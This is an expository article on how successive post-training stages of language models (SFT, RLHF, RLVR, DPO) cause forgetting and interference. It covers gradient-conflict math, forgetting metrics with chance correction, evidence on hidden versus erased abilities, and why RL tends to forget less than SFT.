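# Forgetting and interference between successive fine-tuning stages of language models

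## The stages of post-training and how one can damage another

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts general text well. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. It happens in stages, each of which is a continuous period of training with its own data and objective. Each stage ends in a checkpoint, the saved weights of the model at that point.

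Every stage changes the same weights, so training for mathematics can weaken the tone or the refusals that an earlier stage taught. A poor early checkpoint can also limit what later stages achieve. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of how models learn one task after another, that developers have to measure and control such losses across the whole pipeline rather than at any single fine-tuning step.

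### One assistant through every stage

A company might want a study assistant for university students that solves equations, explains chemistry clearly and declines to help with nerve agents.

Post-training starts from a pretrained model, which has been trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Such a model continues the text it is given instead of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to a question about the capital of France with further questions about Germany and Italy.

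Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this. The company collects prompts with good responses, some of them refusals, and trains the model to reproduce the responses. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probabilities. This is the pretraining loss, minus the prompt's own tokens. The signal is dense: each token of the example counts as the one right continuation, even where a dozen others would have done as well.

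The explanations now have the right form, but some are better than others, and nobody can write down a rule for which. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead. People see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r$ such that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The assistant then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Since the score is only a proxy for human judgement, developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting checkpoint $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

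$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it began. The company could also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model.

Equations are different, because a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) pays, say, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, and response $i$ receives the advantage

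$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

which applies to every token in it. If one attempt in four is right, that attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, the prompt teaches nothing. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, used GRPO for a whole chain of RL stages at NVIDIA (RLHF, then instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering) and dropped the KL penalty entirely.

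Real training sequences are often more complicated than the study assistant's. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with SFT, then RLVR, then SFT again on roughly 800,000 examples, then a second round of RL with both checkable and preference rewards. SFT can therefore come after RL and damage what the model learned from it.

### Why developers train in sequence

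Some instruction training usually has to come before preference training, because a model that can't yet answer questions produces nothing worth comparing or checking.

The rest depends mostly on money, compute and how far each signal can be trusted. Lambert puts the budget for human preference data at $100,000 to $1 million, more than most open research groups can afford. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the SFT of its largest model and 60 for the RLHF stage, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3. A checker for mathematics takes almost no compute to run, but it only covers problems with known answers. A reward model can score anything, but some of its scores are unreliable. When Wang and colleagues left mathematics prompts in their RLHF stage in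 early experiments, the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell by 2%. They had expected this kind of problem, since a reward model judges mathematics less reliably than a rule does, and they removed those prompts.

Tasks also differ in how long their answers take to check and how long their responses run. A rule can verify a mathematical answer orders of magnitude faster than a test harness can run a program, so in a mixed batch the slow checks hold up the rest. Responses range from short chat replies to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Developers often raise the permitted length in steps during training, but a schedule that suits competition mathematics is wasteful for casual conversation.

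Settings differ between phases for similar reasons. OLMo 2, an open model family that Lambert uses as an example, had a peak learning rate (which controls the size of each update) of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT. Sequencing is still optional. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 each had an RL stage that mixed prompts from several reasoning domains.

### Terms for the damage

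Forgetting is the loss of performance or behaviour that the model had before a later training stage. Interference is broader and covers any case where training for one objective worsens another, whether developers train the two in sequence or together. Backward transfer is the opposite effect, in which later training on something else improves performance on an earlier task. In Nemotron-Cascade, for example, the SFT stage taught mathematics and code, and the RLHF stage then raised scores on both, although the final RLHF prompts contained neither. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to shorter and less repetitive responses, which leave more room for reasoning under a fixed length limit.

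On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, rather than taken from people or other models. GRPO and RLHF train on such data. SFT usually doesn't, and DPO can use either kind, depending on where the response pairs came from.

KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

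The KL divergence depends on its direction, so a figure reported without the direction is hard to interpret. If the study assistant refuses a borderline chemistry question 90% of the time before a stage and 50% of the time after it, the divergence is 0.37 with the old checkpoint as $P$ and 0.51 with the new one as $P$. The penalty in the RLHF objective above uses the new model as $P$, so it averages over what the new model writes.

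### How a step on one objective raises the loss on another

Let $A$ be an objective from an earlier stage and $B$ the current one, with losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ and gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ at the current weights. (For an RL stage, take the loss to be minus the expected reward.) A gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step of size $\eta$ on $B$ moves the weights the other way:

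$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_B.$$

For a small step, the loss on $A$ changes by roughly its gradient times the displacement. That is a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$L_A(\theta') - L_A(\theta) \approx g_A \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, loss gradients $g_A = (1, 0)$ and $g_B = (-0.6, 0.8)$, and learning rate $\eta = 0.1$. A training step on $B$ uses only $g_B$. The dot product of the gradients is $-0.6$, so the step changes the loss on $A$ by $-0.1 \times (-0.6) = +0.06$, while the loss on $B$ falls by $0.1 \times (0.36 + 0.64) = 0.1$. If $g_B$ were $(0, 1)$, the gradients would be orthogonal and the loss on $A$ would not change to first order. If the dot product were positive, the loss on $A$ would fall, which is called backward transfer.

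Researchers usually divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives the cosine similarity, here $-0.6$. *GTA* (2025), a method that trains text classifiers with SFT and RL together, treats a negative cosine between the two gradients as a conflict and keeps only the RL part of the update. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies the same test to chat and mathematics within one RL run and also reports conflicts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) extends the idea to single prompts, which interfere negatively when an update that improves one tends to lower the chance of success on the other.

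The formula's most important limit for sequential training is that $g_A$ is close to zero once a stage has run to convergence on $A$. The first step on $B$ then does almost no first-order harm, whatever its direction. The harm comes from curvature, which is how sharply the loss on $A$ bends upwards around its minimum. After a total displacement $\Delta$, the harm is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H_A \Delta$, where $H_A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_A$, so ten equal steps in the same direction do about a hundred times the damage of one. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) points out that most methods manage conflicts between gradients within the same step and don't model interference between consecutive updates, while analyses that do use curvature can require a lot of computation during the training of a large model.

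A near-zero cosine over the whole model is also weak evidence that a new stage won't harm an earlier one. The dot product is a sum over all parts of the network, so agreement in some modules can cancel conflict in others. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found this between mathematics and question answering in joint training, where the full-model cosine was near zero but some modules showed consistent conflict and others synergy. It reports that such local conflict can harm earlier domains, which is a little puzzling because only the sum matters to first order. Curvature may explain the harm. Another possible explanation is that common optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, so the actual step isn't along $-g_B$ and the conflict and agreement may no longer cancel.

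### From addition facts to the alignment tax

Psychologists found this problem in neural networks long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it knew them thoroughly, and then on the 17 that involve a two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this research, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more trials, and to zero by 15 trials. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting catastrophic interference. They and Ratcliff, who found the same effect in a range of similar networks, suggested that the cause was the single set of shared weights that also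 lets such networks generalise.

In later work covered by the review, McRae and Hetherington showed that catastrophic forgetting disappears when a domain has a lot of internal structure and the network has first trained on random samples from it. Pretraining on general text is arguably a much larger version of that preparation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) observes that language models typically don't forget their pretrained knowledge drastically during post-training, but do lose some performance.

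In the InstructGPT work, Ouyang and colleagues called this partial loss an alignment tax, meaning a loss of general capability caused by training for preferences or safety. They trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with SFT and RLHF and tested it on public benchmarks along the way. The scores below come from prompts that included worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
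|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| SST, sentiment classification (accuracy, %) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 |

RLHF lowered the SQuADv2 score by 14 points but did not lower the sentiment classification score. Mixing pretraining updates into RLHF recovered much of the lost performance. Ouyang and colleagues started RLHF from an SFT variant trained on data that included 10% pretraining text, so the model in the middle column may not be the exact starting point for the one in the last column.

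### Erased, or no longer elicited

A lower score isn't enough to tell whether a model has lost an ability or still has it but no longer shows it with the usual prompt. A lost ability has to be relearned from scratch, but if the weights still support it, a different prompt or brief retraining may be enough to restore performance.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that in catastrophic forgetting, updates for a new distribution overwrite the structures that encoded the old one, destroying that knowledge irreversibly unless someone retrains the model. This is too strong as a general claim. The gradient account shows only that the loss on $A$ can rise, not what remains in the weights.

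The evidence from language models points towards recoverable loss, at least for much of what developers measure. Hou and colleagues describe work by Zheng and others on "spurious forgetting", in which the model loses its alignment to the task but keeps the underlying knowledge. Freezing the bottom layers largely prevented this. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Jiang and others in which the declines after fine-tuning came mainly from a lost ability to follow instructions. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, a short refresh on the damaged domain restored performance, which suggests that the model did not have to relearn the ability from scratch.

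Hetherington and Seidenberg developed an early test for this. They measured "savings", the time a network needs to relearn the old material, and often found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly. French adds that later work found cases of more severe forgetting. Tests for unelicited ability therefore have to distinguish these two kinds of forgetting case by case.

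InstructGPT's results probably include both lost abilities and abilities that the model kept but didn't show. On the reading comprehension benchmark DROP, SFT lowered the score from 27.53 to 15.79 when the prompt had no worked examples. With examples, the same SFT model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3's 35.27. The ability was still there, and the model had most likely just stopped giving the short answers that the F1 score rewards. After RLHF, the model scored only 27.78 even with examples, but this doesn't prove that the ability was erased. Briefly retraining the model on reading comprehension, and comparing its rate of improvement with that of a model that never had the ability, would give better evidence.

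## Measuring what a training stage has cost

To measure what a model lost in a training stage, developers need the checkpoints from before and after the stage and a test set fixed before training began. Tests chosen afterwards can easily favor the new model. Developers run both checkpoints on the same items under the same settings and keep the result for every item, because an average hides many of the losses.

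### Counting losses and gains separately

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, which Harmon and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, defines forgetting and backward transfer by counting items. For $N$ items, let $a_i$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\; a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}, \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\; a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}.$$

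Forgetting $F$ is the share of items that went from right to wrong during a training stage, and backward transfer $BT$ is the share that went from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by $BT - F$, so a stage that loses 150 correct answers and gains 150 others looks harmless because average accuracy stays the same. Harmon and colleagues object to relying on this average because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. A model that has learned about one US president still can't answer a question about another one that it forgot.

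It also follows that $F$ is never smaller than the drop in accuracy, and is larger whenever the model correctly answers even one item it previously got wrong. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that Qwen-2-7B fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on the MATH benchmark after fine-tuning, and that the share of items that went from right to wrong was larger than this 6.5-point drop. The paper treats the larger share as evidence that the model lost knowledge, but a single newly correct item is enough to produce such a difference, so the comparison is not evidence either way.

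### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most knowledge benchmarks are multiple choice, and a model that guesses will switch between right and wrong answers without having learned or forgotten anything. If the models before and after a training stage both guess at random on yes-or-no questions, the measured forgetting rate will be 25%, because that share of answers will go from right to wrong by chance.

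To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly among the $k$ options. With mean accuracy $\bar a$, wrong guesses make up $1-\bar a$ of the items. There are $k-1$ wrong options for each right one, so lucky guesses make up $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$. A chance flip from right to wrong needs a lucky guess before the stage and a wrong answer after it:

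$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\bigl(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\bigr).$$

The chance term for backward transfer, $BT_{\text{chance}}$, works out to the same number. The corrected measures subtract it and stop at zero:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0), \qquad BT_{\text{true}} = \max(BT - BT_{\text{chance}},\, 0).$$

Suppose a model takes 1,000 four-option questions before and after a stage, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 70% through 150 losses and 50 gains. Raw forgetting is 15%. Chance accounts for $(0.20/3) \times 0.30 = 0.02$, or 2%, so corrected forgetting is 13% and corrected backward transfer is 3%. (The October 2025 version of the paper has an example in prose with a raw loss of 10% and a corrected loss of about 6%, but its formula gives 8%.)

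A model can't forget what it never knew, so the corrected figure needs a ceiling next to it:

$$F_{\max} = \max\!\left(\frac{k\,\bar a^{\text{pre}} - 1}{k-1},\, 0\right).$$

Here the ceiling is 73%, so a 13% loss means the model forgot a little under a fifth of what it had learned. For a model that started at 40% accuracy, where the ceiling is 20%, the same loss would be nearly two thirds.

The correction is probably too small for most real pairs of checkpoints. It uses the overall error rate after the stage, 30% in the example, as the chance that a lucky guess later turns into a wrong answer, but that chance is 75% if the model still doesn't know the item. Suppose a model knows 733 of the 1,000 answers and guesses the other 267, and the stage makes it forget 133 answers and teaches it nothing. The forgotten items produce about 100 losses, because the model still guesses a quarter of them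 correctly. Guessing twice on the 267 unknown items produces about 50 more losses and 50 gains. The totals, about 150 losses and 50 gains, match the example, so the corrected backward transfer of 3% could come entirely from guessing, although the 13% for forgetting is about right.

Small gains on a multiple-choice test are somewhat suspect because they may come from lucky guesses. A simple check is to run the checkpoint from before the training stage twice, with different sampling seeds or with the options in a different order, and count how many answers switch between right and wrong. Questions with free-form answers, such as equations, mostly avoid this problem because a guess is almost never right.

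### One bad checkpoint or a bad recipe

Using the same questions for both checkpoints also reduces the sampling error. In the example, the standard error of the 10-point drop is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 if each checkpoint had answered a different set of 1,000 questions. An error of 1.4 points is small enough to tell whether one checkpoint is worse than another.

Each training run needs its own measurement, because a second run of the same recipe can give a different result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They had already spent several weeks building new training sets to fix what they took for a problem with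 the data. They estimate that they would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, and both were beyond their budget.

Variation between training runs matters for deciding whether SFT causes more forgetting than DPO, yet many published comparisons rest on one run per method. Someone deciding whether to ship a particular checkpoint can ignore it.

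### Forgetting in released models

Harmon and colleagues applied their measures to nearly 30 pairs of models, each a trained model and its starting checkpoint. The pairs cover continued pretraining on code or mathematics, instruction tuning, and reasoning training with SFT or RL. They tested the models on 12 public benchmarks, which divide into about 100 sub-benchmarks. Every model had to reason step by step and finish with a line containing only the answer letter, and pretrained models also saw worked examples to show them the format. Models could write up to 32,768 tokens per item.

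Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. The figures below are chance-corrected percentages of items.

| Trained model | Starting checkpoint | Forgetting, all items | Backward transfer, all items | Forgetting, "culture" | Backward transfer, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | pretrained | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | pretrained | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
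| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | pretrained | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 22.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | pretrained | 9.3 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 35.0 |
| LIMO-32B (reasoning, little data) | instruction-tuned | 2.6 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | instruction-tuned | 17.7 | 6.7 | 21.8 | 10.4 |

Reasoning training from a pretrained checkpoint gave the largest gains, especially in mathematics, where R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 35.0% of items and lost only 3.3%. Some of this gain is better elicitation, since a pretrained model often has knowledge that its answers don't reflect. Training an instruction-tuned model on a small set of reasoning examples produced few gains or losses. Results with large sets varied a lot. OpenThinker2-32B lost 2.9% of items overall, while the 7B code reasoning model lost 17.7%. Larger models usually forgot somewhat less. In the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned series,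 forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion.

The losses were concentrated in two categories, culture and knowledge, but these names are much broader than the tests behind them. "Culture" consists of two subtests of the BBH benchmark, one about sports and one about film recommendations. "Knowledge" includes object counting and a reading comprehension test. Losses were smaller in academic subjects. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-7B had lost 6.6% of liberal arts items and 5.4% of science and technology items. Harmon and colleagues also grouped sub-benchmarks that showed similar trends, which makes the losses look more concentrated than they would with categories fixed in advance. The results are weak evidence that post-training damages cultural knowledge in general.

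Item counts revealed losses that were hidden in the averages. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which comes from further training of Qwen2.5-7B on code, showed little forgetting by average accuracy, but the item counts showed 7.6% of items lost and 6.2% gained. Some of these losses and gains may be noise, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6 and the chance correction removes only some of the effect of luck.

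These models come from different laboratories, with different data, methods and amounts of training. The survey therefore gives a good idea of what someone who downloads such a model gets, but it can't isolate a cause. The study doesn't separate SFT from RL, because their results looked similar, and its small experiment with merging checkpoints found no reliable benefit.

### Losses outside accuracy benchmarks

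After fine-tuning, a university's study assistant might still answer chemistry questions correctly but start giving two-line explanations or lose its ability to help in Spanish. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a test suite for changes like these. The suite covers what a model can do with an ideal prompt, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions, formats and conversations over several turns. It draws about 14,500 items from 30 benchmarks and reports each result as a percentage change from the starting checkpoint. Another language model judges the responses that a program can't score.

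Thede and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 and 3.3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and on medical data. Their SFT set had 60,000 examples, half from the domain, and their DPO set had 126,000, with 40% from the domain. Each stage was one pass through the data, with the same settings for every model.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss what a model loses in fine-tuning. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

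SFT changed default behaviour most, and the model families differed widely. These are the changes after SFT on legal data, averaged over model sizes:

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting such as bullets and tables | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of the expected content | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

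Consistency over several turns fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. Multilingual robustness fell by up to 29.4% for Llama. Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly in mathematics and code.

DPO from the same starting checkpoints did much less damage. For example, verbosity fell by at most 6.7% and multilingual robustness by about 9%. When Thede and colleagues ran DPO after SFT, it also repaired some of the losses. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its 14.1% loss in coverage became a 4.8% gain. But DPO also lowered Qwen's tool-use score by 5.3% and made Llama models refuse fewer unsafe requests.

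SFT and DPO used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The ranking held across legal, medical and general data, which makes it less likely that one dataset explains it. Thede and colleagues repeated each evaluation with three seeds, which averages out variation between evaluation runs but not between training runs, so differences of one or two percent mean little. The ranking may not extend to other kinds of preference training. In InstructGPT, RLHF lowered reading comprehension scores far more than SFT did.

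A change in default behaviour may also be an improvement. A law firm, for example, could prefer shorter responses. The Gemma models' compliance with underspecified tasks fell by 54.9% after SFT because they increasingly refused them. *CapTrack* counts this as forgetting, but refusing a task that lacks necessary information is often right. Thede and colleagues accept that whether a change is harmful depends on the application, so developers have to judge this themselves for each measure.

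### When a new answer format looks like forgetting

A scoring program has to find the answer in the model's response before marking it. If a training stage changes how the model writes its answers, the program may mark correct ones as wrong.

When Harmon and colleagues read individual responses, they found that models trained on code reasoning gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option, or put the answer inside Python code. They also found that pretrained models specialised in code seemed to have forgotten a lot when the prompt was a plain chat question, but much less when it included a few worked examples. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, lost 17.1% of the mathematics items and gained only 6.9%. A format problem seems a likelier explanation for this than a real loss of mathematical ability.

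The seed experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a similar problem. In the run that scored 68.7, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. The default answer also shifted on a logic test with the options true, false and unknown. Changing only the seed reduced the share of true statements that one model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" to most of them. Its recall on the other two options didn't change, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't regard the shift as a loss of ability.

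Developers can catch most of this by reporting how often the scorer found no answer separately from how often the answer was wrong. They can also ask the same questions in several formats. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to reduce forgetting, repeats its tests with four reworded templates, of which two call for a letter as the answer and two for a digit. The method's advantage persisted under these unseen formats. A loss that appears with only one template probably comes from the format.

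Format losses still matter to users. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT raised a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 40.6% to 65.0%. The same problems came with constraints, such as writing only in lowercase letters, which the fine-tuned model failed to follow. Separate tests of mathematics and instruction following would not show how often a single response solves the problem and follows the constraints, so a test suite needs some items that combine the old ability with the new one.

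### Telling a hidden ability from a lost one

The easiest way to test whether an ability is hidden rather than lost is to change the prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found in 2024, according to Harmon and colleagues' summary, that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference about which task it faces, rather than erasing its abilities. A fine-tuned model may treat every input as the kind of task it was last trained on. If a few worked examples in the prompt restore the old score, as they did for InstructGPT's SFT model on DROP, the ability is still there.

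If no prompt recovers the ability, the next test is brief retraining, but this may teach the ability again, so recovery alone proves little about whether it survived. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. When they then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They retrained the model for one epoch on questions about half of the original data and tested it on the other half. The retraining set contained none of the test answers, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. The retrained model scored nearly 100% when retraining began after the first 150 steps, and 96% when it began at the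 end of the second task.

The same team also removed refusals from a chat model with ten examples, then restored them with ten others. This result is weaker evidence because the team did not compare the model with one that never learned to refuse.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) followed this up with a more detailed account, in which part of the loss is temporary and part is permanent. They also used invented biographies, but split the possible answers (cities, employers and so on) into two halves, one for the people in group A and the other for those in group B. They pretrained a model on both groups, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed early, then partly recovered while the model learned the new facts, even though group A never reappeared in training. After that, it slowly declined.

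The questions about all these people have a similar form, so an update that pushes the new people's answers towards B's half pushes everyone else's the same way. Let $z_a(t)$ be the scores (logits) that the model gives to the possible answers for an old fact $a$ after $t$ steps of fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues split the change into two parts,

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t),$$

where $c(t)$ is the average change over all of group A's facts about the same attribute and $v_a(t)$ is the remainder for that one fact. When they subtracted $c(t)$, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline was left. The shared part had hidden the facts without erasing them. The individual part accumulates, and it is the real loss.

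They then tried this on a real pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, by tracking its recall of facts learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on invented people produced the same collapse, recovery and slow decline. Fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers produced a decline that never reversed, which looked like erasure. Yet most of the old facts came back when the researchers removed the largest singular component, roughly the dominant direction, from the update to each weight matrix. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it is useful for diagnosing forgetting but not for repairing it.

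These experiments are about facts, and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model. It isn't clear how far the results apply to reasoning, tone or refusals. Still, the results are a good reason for developers to test several checkpoints within a stage, not just the last one. A sudden early drop may reverse by itself, so a stage that stops early may look more destructive than if it had run to the end. A slow decline that continues after the model has learned the new material is more worrying.

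### What to test at each stage boundary

Whatever one stage teaches, the next can damage, so the suite has to grow as training goes on. For the study assistant, the developers could add tests in this order and keep all the earlier ones:

| After this stage | Tests to add before the next one |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Factual questions, reading comprehension and several languages, with worked examples in the prompt |
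| SFT | The same questions as plain chat, requested formats, conversations of several turns, refusals |
| RLHF | Clarity and coverage of chemistry explanations, typical length, willingness to say that information is missing |
| RLVR | Equations, and equations that come with unrelated instructions about format |

Developers should run each knowledge test with two prompts, one like those users will give the model and another with worked examples. If only the first score falls, the stage has changed the model's default behaviour or format, and a small repair may be enough. If both scores fall by more than the difference between two runs of the old checkpoint, developers can retrain the model briefly on items separate from the test and see how much of the lost performance returns. The KL divergence between the old and new checkpoints on a fixed set of prompts is also easy to record and may help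 predict forgetting.

The summary should not let gains cancel losses. *InstructReplay* (2026) uses fixed subsets of five benchmarks, which cover instruction following, knowledge, mathematics, mixed reasoning and code. With $G_k^0$ and $G_k$ as the scores on benchmark $k$ before and after training, it reports

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \max(0,\; G_k^0 - G_k)$$

together with the largest single decline. If one score falls by 10 points and the other four rise by 2.5 each, the ordinary average doesn't change at all, but this measure gives 2 points and the largest decline is 10. It still works on benchmark averages, so the item counts belong next to it.

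Finally, before the stage starts, the developers should write down how large a drop in score they will accept on each test. If they wait until after an expensive run, they may be tempted to accept a 5-point drop they would have rejected beforehand.

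## Why some training methods forget less than others

Developers can often teach a skill in a later stage with either SFT or RL. To improve the study assistant's equations, for example, the company could use RLVR or SFT on worked solutions. With SFT, the model learns fast and developers need good responses but no checker. RL requires a checker or a reward model, and the model has to generate many responses for every update.

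SFT can learn a new task in far fewer steps than GRPO. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) taught two vision-language models to reassemble images cut into nine shuffled pieces. Both models started at zero accuracy. SFT on outside data took 200 to 4,100 steps to reach accuracies between 53% and 80%, while GRPO took 27,360 steps, with smaller batches, to reach 66% and 75%. GRPO could improve from zero, probably because the reward gave partial credit for each correctly placed piece.

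One reason to accept this cost is that RL tends to do less damage to what the model could already do.

### The comparison in *RL's Razor*

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. SFT and GRPO used the same prompts. SFT trained on worked answers from stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks for the language models and on opening and closing drawers for the robot model.

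A gentler training run learns less and also forgets less, so comparing one run per method would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved between learning and forgetting. GRPO improved performance on the new task while scores on the old tasks barely changed. SFT's gains came with drops in those scores, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small improvement meant a large drop. When the team repeated SFT on the chemistry questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, reaching high accuracy on the new task led to substantial losses at every size.

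### Two ways to be always right

One explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and RL finds one close to where the model started. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Only B and C are right.

One way to fix the model is to discard A and keep the right answers in their old proportion, so that B gets 0.75 and C gets 0.25. The divergence from the old model is

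$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = 0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.3} + 0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.1} = \log 2.5 \approx 0.92 \text{ nats}.$$

Another way is to imitate a teacher who always answers C. The divergence is then $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ nats. Both new models are always right, but the second is much further from the original model.

This holds in general. If $S$ is the set of right answers, $p$ the old model and $q$ any model that is always right, then

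$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = -\log p(S) + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\bigr).$$

The first term is the same for every solution, 0.92 here. The second term is zero only if $q$ keeps the right answers in their original proportions, and it adds 1.39 for the teacher who always answers C.

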